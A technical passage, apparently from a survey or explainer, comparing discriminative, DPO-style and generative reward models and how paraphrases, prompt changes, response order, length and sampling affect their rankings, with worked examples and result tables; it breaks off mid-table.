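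The reference model is usually the model from which training started, so the trained model and the reference model are identical at first and every response scores zero. Rafailov and colleagues use a model already trained on example responses, ideally the one that wrote the responses in the preference pairs. If that model is unavailable, they train a substitute to write the chosen responses.

The choice of reference model matters because the baseline works only for wording to which the reference model and the starting model assign similar probabilities. Otherwise, the difference between the two models also affects the score. For example, if the reference model assigned a Markdown heading a much lower probability than the starting model did, headings would raise the score even if preference training had left their probability unchanged.

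The reference model does not explain why DPO-style and discriminative models generalise differently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* found experimentally that the gap remained without the reference model in the DPO-style score.

### Changes to the prompt

A change to the prompt can alter the probability of every token in both responses, even though their text stays the same. It affects four log-probabilities, because the trained model and the reference model each compute one for the chosen response and one for the rejected one. The invented numbers below show what might happen when someone adds a stray web link to the prompt.

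| Response and prompt | Trained model | Reference model | Score with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, original prompt | −40.0 | −44.0 | 0.40 |
| Rejected, original prompt | −50.0 | −52.5 | 0.25 |
| Chosen, prompt with link | −43.0 | −46.8 | 0.38 |
| Rejected, prompt with link | −52.0 | −54.6 | 0.26 |

The log-probabilities fall by between 2.0 and 3.0, but the scores change by no more than 0.02. Most of the effect cancels because the link makes each response less probable under both models. The gap between the two responses' scores shrinks only from 0.15 to 0.12. A shift common to both scores would leave this gap unchanged, as in a discriminative model.

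Z(x) also changes with the prompt, but both responses still share the same prompt, so their ranking remains meaningful. A change in one response's score is harder to interpret, because the omitted term may differ between the original and changed prompts.

This cancellation is deduced from the formula, and it could fail in practice if the link affects the response's probability differently under the trained model and the reference model. If many training prompts contained links, and the chosen responses discussed them, training might have changed how a link affects the probability of a response. The reference model would not have changed, so the difference would appear in the score.

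### How training on one pair changes other scores

A DPO-style model has to assign probabilities to whole responses, but Noam Razin and colleagues prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that it can rank responses correctly without being able to write the correct ones. They look for the cause of poor ranking in how each type of model learns. They examine how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of another response, such as a paraphrase.

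Let the training pair have prompt x, chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, and let the other response be ȳ, with prompt x̄. To make the mathematics tractable, Razin and colleagues assume that training does not change the hidden states. Training then adjusts only the head u in a discriminative model and only the final layer in a DPO-style model. That layer holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. They justify the assumption by noting that some competitive reward models, such as ArmoRM, were trained with frozen hidden states.

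For a discriminative model, the change in the other response's score is

$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta \, g \, \left\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}}, \; h_{x,y^{+}} - h_{x,y^{-}} \right\rangle$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and g is the factor 1 − σ(gap) for the training pair. Each h is the final hidden state for a prompt and response. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the corresponding entries of two vectors and adds the products. It is large and positive when both vectors are long and point in similar directions.

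For example, suppose the chosen response has the hidden state (1, 0) and the rejected response has (0, 1), so the difference is (1, −1). The inner product with this difference is 1 for the chosen response and 0.7 for a paraphrase of it at (0.9, 0.2). The training step therefore raises the paraphrase's score 70 per cent as much as the original's, even if the two share no words. This works only if the paraphrase's hidden state is similar to the original's, which the equation does not guarantee.

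For a DPO-style model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta \, g \, \beta^2 \left( \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^{+}) \left\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}_{<k}}, h_{x,y^{+}_{<l}} \right\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^{-}) \left\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}_{<k}}, h_{x,y^{-}_{<l}} \right\rangle \right) + O(\eta^2)$$

The index k runs over the tokens of the other response, and l runs over the tokens of a training response. The hidden states are those just before each token, which the model uses to predict that token. The factor β appears twice because it multiplies both the score in the loss and the score whose change we measure. The last term, O(η²), covers effects that are negligible when the learning rate is small.

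The main difference from the discriminative equation is the coefficient ρ, which multiplies every inner product. For a training response v, which is either y⁺ or y⁻, it is

$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar{y}_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar{y}_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar{x}, \bar{y}_{<k}) + \left\langle \pi(\cdot \mid \bar{x}, \bar{y}_{<k}), \pi(\cdot \mid x, v_{<l}) \right\rangle$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The second subtracts the probability of the other response's token at the training response's position, and the third subtracts the probability of the training token at the other response's position. The last term adds the probability that two tokens, one drawn at random from the model's prediction at each position, would be the same.

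When the tokens match, ρ is positive and the equation works much like the discriminative one. ρ can be negative when the tokens differ, most likely for words that could replace each other, because each has a high probability where the other appears. An unrelated word has a low probability there and is affected much less.

For example, a prompt might ask for a one-word description of Jupiter's size compared with the Earth's. The model might give "big" a probability of 0.4, "large" 0.3, "small" 0.2 and "little" 0.1, and be trained with "big" as the preferred response and "small" as the rejected one. All four words follow the same prompt, so they have the same hidden state before them and the overlap is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30.

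| Word being scored | ρ with chosen word "big" | ρ with rejected word "small" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| large | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| small | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| little | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The change in each word's score is proportional to the last column. Training raises "big" and lowers "small", as it should, but it also lowers "large", which is as good an answer as "big". The probabilities must add up to one, so making one word more probable leaves less for the others. "Large" and "little" fall by the same amount, so the model learns nothing about which of them is better.

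In longer responses, training can move the scores in the wrong direction. Suppose "large" ends the sentence "Jupiter dwarfs the Earth because it is large", at a point where the model assigns probability 0.5 to "big" and 0.1 to "small". Suppose also that "little" ends a sentence where those two probabilities are swapped. If the hidden states before these two words align equally well with the one in the training example, the difference in the last column becomes −0.4 for "large" and +0.4 for "little". Training on "big" over "small" would then lower the score of the good paraphrase and raise that of the bad one.

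That calculation covers only the last word of each sentence, and the other words would add more terms. But it shows how a DPO-style model could learn its training pairs perfectly and still rank paraphrases in reverse, as Razin and colleagues observed in a controlled experiment.

### Theorem 2 and its assumptions

Razin and colleagues turn this argument into a formal result, their Theorem 2, for a very simple setting. It rests on three assumptions:

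- Training does not change the hidden states.
- Every response in the training data is one token long.
- Both types of model are able to rank every training pair correctly.

Training starts from the reference model, and the learning rate must be below a limit that depends on β and the length of the hidden states. The test pairs can have any prompt, but their responses must be single tokens that never appear as responses in the training data.

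Under these conditions, both models eventually rank every training pair correctly. The DPO-style model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 0.5 throughout training, however well the hidden states capture meaning. The discriminative model eventually correctly ranks every test pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the shortest head vector that scores every chosen training response at least 1 higher than the rejected response in its pair.

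The proof for the DPO-style model is short. For one-token responses, the gap between two scores is

$$r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}) = \beta \left\langle \Delta U_{y^{+}} - \Delta U_{y^{-}}, \; h_x \right\rangle$$

where h_x is the hidden state at the end of the prompt and ΔU is how far training has moved a token's row of weights from its starting value. Training moves the row of a token only if that token appears as a response in the training data. For two unseen tokens, both changes are zero and the scores are tied. The definition of accuracy counts a tie as half correct, which is where the 0.5 comes from.

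A discriminative model learns one scoring vector and applies it to every response. In this setting, a DPO-style model instead learns a separate vector for each token, so what it learns about "big" does not carry over to "large".

The result for the discriminative model guarantees good accuracy only if the separator also ranks the new responses correctly, which depends on the hidden states. In a controlled experiment with paraphrases, Razin and colleagues found that the separator ranked all pairs correctly with instruction-tuned base models and about 97 per cent with the others. The paraphrases were short statements of agreement or disagreement, so real responses may be less well separated.

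The figure of 0.5 is a poor forecast for real reward models because it applies only to unseen single tokens. A paraphrase of a long answer usually keeps many of the original words, and a large training set contains most common words. The tie also depends on both tokens directly following the same prompt. In longer responses, the words before each token differ, and the Jupiter sentences show how this could push accuracy below 0.5. Matching words could also keep it well above 0.5.

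Fixing the hidden states is a more serious limitation, because it removes one way for a DPO-style model to learn about synonyms. If training could change h_x, it would move h_x towards the row for "big" and away from the row for "small". Language models often have similar rows for words with similar uses. If the rows for "large" and "little" were similar to those for "big" and "small" respectively, the same movement would raise "large" relative to "little", which would break the tie correctly.

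Razin and colleagues acknowledge that changing hidden states would add terms to their equations that are hard to interpret because they depend on the network's design. They argue from their experiments, in which they trained all the parameters, that these terms do not counteract the mechanism. That is evidence about the models they tested, but the theory sets no limit on the size of the terms. Liu, Li and colleagues found a high score for a token absent from the training data, which shows that full training can change the scores of unseen tokens substantially, and not always in a useful way.

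Theorem 2 concerns new responses. For new prompts, Razin and colleagues cite a more favourable result, a proof by Im and Li (2025) that, under similar conditions, DPO-style models can generalise well if the responses are the same as in training. The formula for the score gap suggests why. When training has already moved the rows for both responses, a changed prompt affects the gap only through h_x, much as it affects a discriminative score through the final hidden state. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect DPO-style models to handle reworded responses worse than discriminative models do, but no similar reason to expect them to do worse with typing errors or stray links in the prompt.

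## Generative reward models: a verdict given as text

Like a DPO-style model, a generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token. But it takes the response as input and predicts a verdict on it. The verdict may be a single token or the last line of a long written analysis.

Many generative reward models are general-purpose language models prompted to evaluate responses, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. Others are trained further on preference pairs or on solutions marked right or wrong. Both kinds can be called judges because they produce verdicts in the same way.

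### Judges that compare two responses

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pairwise judge. The model reads one sequence containing the user's prompt, two responses and the fixed judging template that surrounds them. The model is to answer "A" if the first response is better on quality, relevance and clarity, or "B" if the second is. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of "A" is its confidence that the first response is better. Training raises the log-probability of the correct letter.

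If U_A and U_B are the final layer's rows of weights for the two letters, and h is the hidden state at the end of the input, then

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)} = \sigma\big((U_A - U_B) \cdot h\big)$$

This is close to the formula for a discriminative reward model. The vector U_A − U_B replaces the head u, and a change of wording matters only if it moves h along that vector. But a discriminative model computes a separate hidden state for each response, whereas a generative model computes a single hidden state that depends on the template, both responses and their order, so all of these can affect the verdict.

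Wang and colleagues also connect the two training losses. They use label smoothing, which assigns a small share ε of the training target to the wrong letter. If d is the gap (U_A − U_B) · h when "A" is the correct letter, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma(d) + \epsilon \, d$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises a wide gap. With ε = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the loss is lowest when d is 2.2 and the confidence is 0.9. The plain Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as d grows.

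Reinforcement learning needs a reward for a single response, not a verdict on a pair. Wang and colleagues therefore have a language model write a reference response for comparison. They show the new response y first and then second, and average the two probabilities that it wins:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{P(A \mid y \text{ first}) + P(B \mid y \text{ second})}{2}$$

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, propose using the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the reward instead, where p is the probability that the new response beats the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this equals the gap between the two responses' scores. A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2.

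The choice between these numbers affects any measurement of confidence. Zang and colleagues compute confidence from the gap between two scores. If the scores are probabilities, the gap cannot exceed 1, so the confidence cannot exceed 0.73 even when the judge is certain. If the gap is the log-odds, the confidence equals the judge's own probability.

Choosing the best of many responses is also difficult because pairwise verdicts can form a cycle. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a current favourite and comparing it with each remaining response in turn. If there is a cycle, the winner depends on which pair is compared first.

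### Verifiers that answer "Yes" or "No"

A judge can also assess one response at a time, so that there is no order of presentation to affect it. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained Gemma models to check solutions to mathematics and word-manipulation problems. After the problem and the solution, the prompt asks "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The training target is "Yes" for a correct solution and "No" for an incorrect one. The score is the probability of "Yes":

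$$r(x,y) = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, \text{question})$$

For best-of-n sampling, the probability is more useful than the word alone, because solutions with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 would both get a "Yes". *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses such a verifier's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning, and also gives the verifier a reference answer.

### Reasoning before the verdict

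The judges described so far reach a verdict in one pass through the network. A judge can instead write out its reasoning, called a rationale, and then give a verdict that depends on the rationale as well as the original input. Because the model samples the rationale token by token, a second attempt may produce a different one. Zhang and colleagues therefore generate K rationales, usually 32, and average the resulting scores:

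$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i, \text{question})$$

Here v_i is the i-th rationale. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and does not count verdicts.

In one example, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20 per cent off for buying both. The solution overlooks the word "each" and gives the bundle price as $8 instead of $16. A discriminative model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the expected price, found the mismatch and gave an average score of 0.0015 across its rationales. For a solution with an arithmetic slip on a harder algebra problem, the average was 0.438. An average so close to one half means that the rationales led to conflicting or uncertain verdicts.

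Mahan and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters compares two responses in writing and picks a winner. It does this 32 times, and the majority verdict decides. If 20 of the 32 verdicts favour a response, its estimated probability of winning is 0.625 and its log-odds reward is 0.51.

Before any training, reasoning and voting raised this model's accuracy on RewardBench from 60.6 to 75.2 per cent, compared with naming the winner immediately. After training, the vote added 3.8 points on RewardBench. (How generative and discriminative models compare on new data is a separate matter, which needs experiments with the same data and base model.)

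The best of their trained judges was trained with DPO to favour those of its own rationales that led to the right verdict over those that led to the wrong one. Another version was trained on rationales written by a model that had been given the right verdict. It did as well as the first on data like its training set, but worse than the untrained judge on the less familiar pairs in RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that these rationales differed too much from what the judge would write itself.

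The reasoning reward models of 2025 and 2026 extend this design. RM-R1 and Reward Reasoning Model (both 2025) write long analyses before stating a preference. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses two models. The first writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt, and the second uses it to compare the responses. Both models learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the final verdict is correct and 0 otherwise.

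*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that can give its verdict either as the first token or after reasoning. A rule based on the model's confidence determines when it reasons, which cut token use by 22.5 per cent. A typing error that lowers the confidence of the first verdict could therefore change whether the model reasons.

When the reasoning ends in "A" or "B", a single run shows only which response won. A finer reward requires the probability of the verdict token or the share of votes over several runs.

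### Where a harmless change can enter

Paraphrasing one response changes the hidden state from which the model predicts its verdict, as in the other families. In a pairwise judge, it can also change the hidden states of the other response if the paraphrased response comes first, because the network computes all of them with the paraphrase in its context.

The template adds text that discriminative and DPO-style models usually lack, and its wording can favour one kind of answer. For example, listing "level of detail" as a merit gives a judge a reason to prefer longer answers. Mahan and colleagues show this with the ocean-animals pair from RewardBench, in which the user asked for two species and the rejected response named three. The untrained judge worked through helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It called these the factors mentioned earlier, so they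 probably came from the template. The judge chose the longer answer, which did better on depth and detail.

Single words can matter too. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, when language models compare quantities, their answers tend to shift towards the word used in the question, so logically equivalent questions containing "more", "less" or "equal" get different answers. A template that asks which response is "better" may therefore give different results from one that asks which is "worse", though the survey's example concerns mathematics problems rather than judging.

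Written reasoning can also affect the verdict, because every later token depends on what the model has already written. In the ocean-animals example, the untrained judge began by writing that both responses gave two species "or more" and that the longer list could be more helpful, which treated a request for two species as a request for at least two. Its later points and its verdict followed from that reading. The trained judge also wrote that the short answer lacked depth, but it then wrote that the user had asked for exactly two species, and it chose correctly.

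A typing error in the prompt could cause a similar misreading, which would then affect the judge's rationale and verdict. Reasoning could also protect against such errors if the judge begins by restating the request correctly, because the rest of its analysis can then rely on the corrected version.

### Order of presentation

Many pairwise judges show position bias, a tendency to favour the response in a particular position. Suppose a judge gives the following probabilities that the chosen response is better, before and after that response is paraphrased.

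| Version of the chosen response | Shown first | Shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| Paraphrased | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The average falls below 0.5, so the paraphrase flips the verdict. A test that used only one order would not have detected this, because the judge is right both before and after the paraphrase when the chosen response comes first, and wrong both times when it comes second.

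The average works because it separates the effect of content from the effect of order. If the first position adds a fixed amount to a response's probability and the second subtracts the same amount, the original figures equal 0.5 + 0.075 ± 0.125, where 0.075 is the chosen response's advantage on content and 0.125 is the effect of its position. After the paraphrase, the figures equal 0.5 − 0.04 ± 0.16, so the chosen response has a small disadvantage on content and the order effect is larger.

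This also explains why, as the survey notes, position bias is most pronounced when two responses are close in quality. An order effect of 0.125 reverses a lead of 0.075 but not one of 0.3.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a stricter rule, which records a tie unless the same response wins in both orders. Under that rule, the example above is a tie both before and after the paraphrase. The same judge on the same pair can therefore appear stable or unstable, depending on how the tester combines the two orders. Both methods double the number of judgements. Developers can also train a judge to be less biased by rewarding it for giving the same verdict in both orders as well as for being correct.

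### Telling a judge to ignore style

A generative judge accepts instructions, so a developer can change its criteria without retraining it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the judge to ignore the order of the responses and penalise unnecessary length. Similarly, Zang and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore style and format when comparing policies. Discriminative and DPO-style models compute their scores from fixed weights, and neither design provides a way to give such instructions.

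However, an instruction is only more input text, and the model may not fully follow it. It can also overcorrect, so that a judge told to penalise length may mark down an answer that needed the extra detail. The only way to know whether an instruction has made a judge more robust is to perturb the responses and compare how much its verdicts change with and without the instruction.

### Variation between identical runs

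A discriminative model is normally expected to give the same text the same score every time, but a judge that samples its reasoning can change its verdict when the input hasn't changed. If the judge picks the chosen response in 60 per cent of its samples, two runs on identical input will disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If each run is a majority vote over 33 samples, they will still disagree about 21 per cent of the time.

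A tester who ran such a judge once on the original pair and once on a perturbed pair could mistake this variation for an effect of the perturbation. The tester can measure the variation by also repeating the unchanged input. If votes flip 21 per cent of the time on unchanged pairs and 25 per cent on perturbed pairs, the perturbation accounts for only about four percentage points.

The drop from 0.575 to 0.46 in the order example would also be hard to detect from sampled verdicts. With 32 verdicts for each version of the pair, 16 in each order, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12, as large as the drop. A tester would need many more samples of that pair, or an average over many pairs.

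Reading the probability of the verdict token, instead of sampling a verdict, avoids this randomness if the judge writes no reasoning. When the judge reasons first, this removes only the randomness of the last step, because the reasoning is still sampled. A system that also samples a rubric has one more source of variation.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable next token, reduces the variation but does not always remove it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 16 judges three to five times on each item at temperature zero. Test–retest reliability, for which 1 means perfect agreement between runs, averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of pairs with expert preferences, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Earlier studies that they cite found that judges repeated their verdict more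 than 95 per cent of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70 per cent at temperature one.

A judge can give consistent verdicts across runs without being robust. One that always picked the first response, for example, would be perfectly consistent. In the same study, Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and also the strongest position bias.

### Measured effects of order

Norman and colleagues give the broadest recent measurements of position bias. In March and April 2026, they tested 21 general-purpose models on 2,391 response pairs from MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. They define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the response in position A. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the response in one position about 69 per cent of the time. Bias also differed widely between models from the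 same developer, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125 compared with 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This measure can miss reversals, because a judge that favours the first response on some pairs and the second on others may still average near 0.5. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, counts these reversals directly.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
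|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-5 | 0.052 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Median of 16 judges | not given | 9% | 17% |

Of these three models, GPT-4o-mini had the smallest position bias but the highest flip rates. Most of the increase in flip rates from MT-Bench to JudgeBench probably reflects difficulty, since order matters more when the judge is unsure which answer is right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, whose flip rates on JudgeBench were 0.58 times those on MT-Bench. They were also among the most accurate judges on JudgeBench.

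Small models can be much more sensitive to the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the verdict failed to reverse when the answers changed places. The rate was 25.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

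The same judge can also behave differently on another task. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries of news articles from the SummEval dataset. It found 908 order-dependent comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also strongly favoured the second position, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no overall preference. Yet Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. Testers therefore need to measure order effects on the task and template they plan to use.

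### Measured effects of length and format

The evidence on length is more favourable. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two responses, and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, but they used only one template and warn against assuming that the problem is solved.

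The correlation can't separate a bias towards length from a real link between length and quality, because the pairs contain natural answers that differ in both. A more direct test would pad one response with sentences that add no information and see whether the verdict changed. Norman and colleagues did not test layout either, so their finding doesn't show whether Markdown, headings or bullet points affect the verdict.

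Some judges have also accepted answers with no real content at all.

### Whether reasoning reduces order effects

The most systematic evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models English questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They placed the correct answer at option A for every question, then at B, C and D in turn, and recorded the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst accuracy. A model unaffected by position would have a difference near zero.

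| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Telling the models to think step by step reduced the order effect in six of the eight. It made no difference for GPT-5.2 and slightly increased the effect for DeepSeek-V3.2, which improved when Li and colleagues switched on its built-in long reasoning.

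As the middle column shows, a template with five worked examples made the order effect far worse in three models, though it reduced the effect in the other five. Li and colleagues point out that one letter may be the correct answer more often than the others in such examples, which could teach a model to favour it.

Reasoning also helped less in other languages. With the same step-by-step instruction, the difference rose to 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and to 27.5 points for Qwen3-30B in Japanese.

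These results may not carry over fully to reward models. A multiple-choice question has one correct option, which a model can often find by reasoning, without comparing positions. Two acceptable answers to an open request may be close in quality, which is when the order effect is strongest. The study by Norman and colleagues cannot settle this, because they suppressed the built-in reasoning of the models that have it.

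Tests on actual comparisons are less encouraging. *Tampered ML* (2026) asks models to choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. Models often chose the original when the two designs were shown in one order but not in the other. In these cases, the rationale for the correct choice usually identified the planted flaw. For Claude Opus 4.6, it did so 92.0 per cent of the time, as judged by another language model.

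The correct verdicts were therefore mostly not lucky guesses. The model could find the flaw, but whether it did depended on the order. Even when models chose correctly in both orders, several reasoned for longer and reported less confidence if the original came second.

Training a model to reason about preferences does not remove the problem either. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares its own model with RRM-7B and RM-R1-7B, two reasoning reward models with 7 billion parameters. Changing the order of the responses changed their results by 9.9 to 46.2 points. Reasoning judges of this size still need to be shown both orders, because a tester who uses only one may measure the effect of position instead of that of a perturbation.

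## Comparisons with training data and base model held fixed

Two released reward models from different families usually also differ in base model, training data and size, and any of these could explain why one is more robust. To attribute the difference to the family itself, researchers must train both kinds of model from the same base model on the same preference pairs, varying only how the model computes its judgement.

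Training data can easily matter more than the choice of reward model family. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on three datasets. Human annotators chose the better responses in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 chose them in UltraFeedback. The table gives each model's average accuracy on RewardBench.

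| Training data | Discriminative | DPO-style |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 56.3% | 60.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 68.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 69.4% | 63.8% |

Changing the training data moved the discriminative model's accuracy by up to 13 points, while changing the model family moved accuracy by 4 to 7. The DPO-style model trained on UltraFeedback is more than 7 points ahead of the discriminative model trained on Chatbot Arena, but almost 6 points behind the discriminative model trained on UltraFeedback.

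Comparing two designs on the same data still requires choosing training settings, and the best learning rate for one design may be poor for the other. Lin and colleagues searched for the settings that gave each design its best accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They then trained the discriminative models for one pass over the data, and the DPO-style models for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* instead uses the same settings for both designs and checks that both fit the training pairs about equally well. Both approaches are reasonable, and a result that holds under both is more convincing than one that holds under only one.

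### Accuracy on unseen datasets

A developer who trains a policy with DPO also gets a reward model without further training, since the policy's probabilities can be used to score responses. Lin and colleagues investigated whether this score ranks responses as well as a separately trained discriminative model does.

They used three instruction-tuned base models and trained each on one of the three datasets above, with three random seeds. They measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five unseen datasets, which included chat, summaries and answers to questions. Here are the accuracies averaged over the three training datasets.

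| Base model | Familiar data: discriminative | Familiar data: DPO-style | Unseen data: discriminative | Unseen data: DPO-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

On familiar data, the discriminative and DPO-style models performed about equally well, with the discriminative model scoring higher in 52 per cent of the experiments. On unseen data it scored higher in over 90 per cent, and Lin and colleagues report a mean gap of 3 points and a maximum of 7. Averaged over the base models, scores on unseen data fell by about 10 points for the discriminative models and about 13 for the DPO-style models, so most of the loss was common to both designs.

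The gap also varied with the datasets. For Gemma-2B, the DPO-style model did better in 4 of the 15 combinations of training set and unseen test set, including training on Chatbot Arena and testing on Nectar, another chat dataset. The widest gap in the other direction was 5 points, for models trained on HH-RLHF and tested on pairs from Nectar.

Two further tests changed the prompts and the responses separately. For new prompts, the researchers trained Gemma-2B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles, which the same annotators had labelled. For new responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write the responses, and GPT-4 labelled the new pairs. The DPO-style model was less accurate in both tests.

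The DPO-style model's weaker ranking also led to a weaker policy. Lin and colleagues used each reward model in iterative DPO, where the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on that pair. Both policies started from a length-corrected win rate of 10.1 per cent against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. After two rounds, the rate was 13.9 per cent with the discriminative model and 11.1 per cent with the DPO-style one. This experiment used only Gemma-2B.

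These results are weak evidence about robustness to surface perturbations, because Nectar differs from HH-RLHF in its topics, in the language models that wrote the answers and in who judged them. A drop in accuracy on Nectar could reflect a surface shift, where the responses express familiar content in unfamiliar words, or a domain shift, where the subject is new, as when a reward model trained on chat has to rank computer code.

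### Paraphrases of agreement and disagreement

Razin and colleagues, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, designed a small experiment in which only the wording changes. Each prompt asks whether the language model agrees with a given statement. The chosen response always agrees and the rejected one always disagrees. The researchers wrote four versions of each response for training and two paraphrases of each for testing.

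| | Agreement (chosen) | Disagreement (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "A truthful reply is" or "In my view, the answer is", then "yes" or "sure" | "Considering the statement, I say" or "My judgement:", then "no" or "never" |
| Paraphrased | "My response would be", then "certainly" or "absolutely" | "I lean toward", then "not really" or "nope" |

The experiment used 80 training prompts and 40 held-out prompts, with four base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three seeds. With the original responses, the discriminative and DPO-style models ranked every pair correctly on both sets of prompts. With the paraphrases, the discriminative models still ranked every pair correctly, but the accuracy of the DPO-style models fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the held-out prompts.

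A model that had learned nothing about the new words would have an accuracy of about 0.5. The DPO-style models had an accuracy of 0.02, which means they had learned a preference and applied it backwards, scoring "nope" above "certainly" almost every time.

Competition between words could produce this reversal, as in the earlier calculation with "large" and "little". Here probability moves from "certainly" and "absolutely" to "yes" and "sure", and from "no" and "never" to "nope".

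The opening words may also have contributed. Half of the rejected training responses begin with "My" and none of the chosen ones do, so training should make "My" less probable as a first word. Both paraphrases of agreement also begin with "My", so a DPO-style model would score them lower from the first token, before it reached the word that carries the meaning. Wording would still cause the error, but through a word the paraphrases share with the wrong answers rather than through competition between synonyms. The experiment does not separate the two causes. The discriminative models were trained on the same phrases and did not make this error.

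The figure of 0.02 is so extreme partly because the test uses only four combinations of two chosen and two rejected paraphrases, so a model that gets these wrong for one prompt will probably get them wrong for most. The reversal is well established, since Razin and colleagues found it again with higher and lower learning rates and with values of β from 0.005 to 0.1. But longer and more varied answers should produce errors in both directions, and the next experiment supports this.

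### Paraphrased and translated chat responses

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and tested on 200 others. They used six instruction-tuned base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and again ran three seeds. GPT-4.1 made three more versions of the test set by rewriting both responses in each pair but not the prompts: one paraphrased with as little overlap in wording as possible, one translated into French and one translated into Spanish.

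The table shows mean accuracy and the share of the 18 matched runs that each design won. The researchers counted a difference within one percentage point as a tie.

| Test responses | Discriminative | DPO-style | Runs won by discriminative | Runs won by DPO-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
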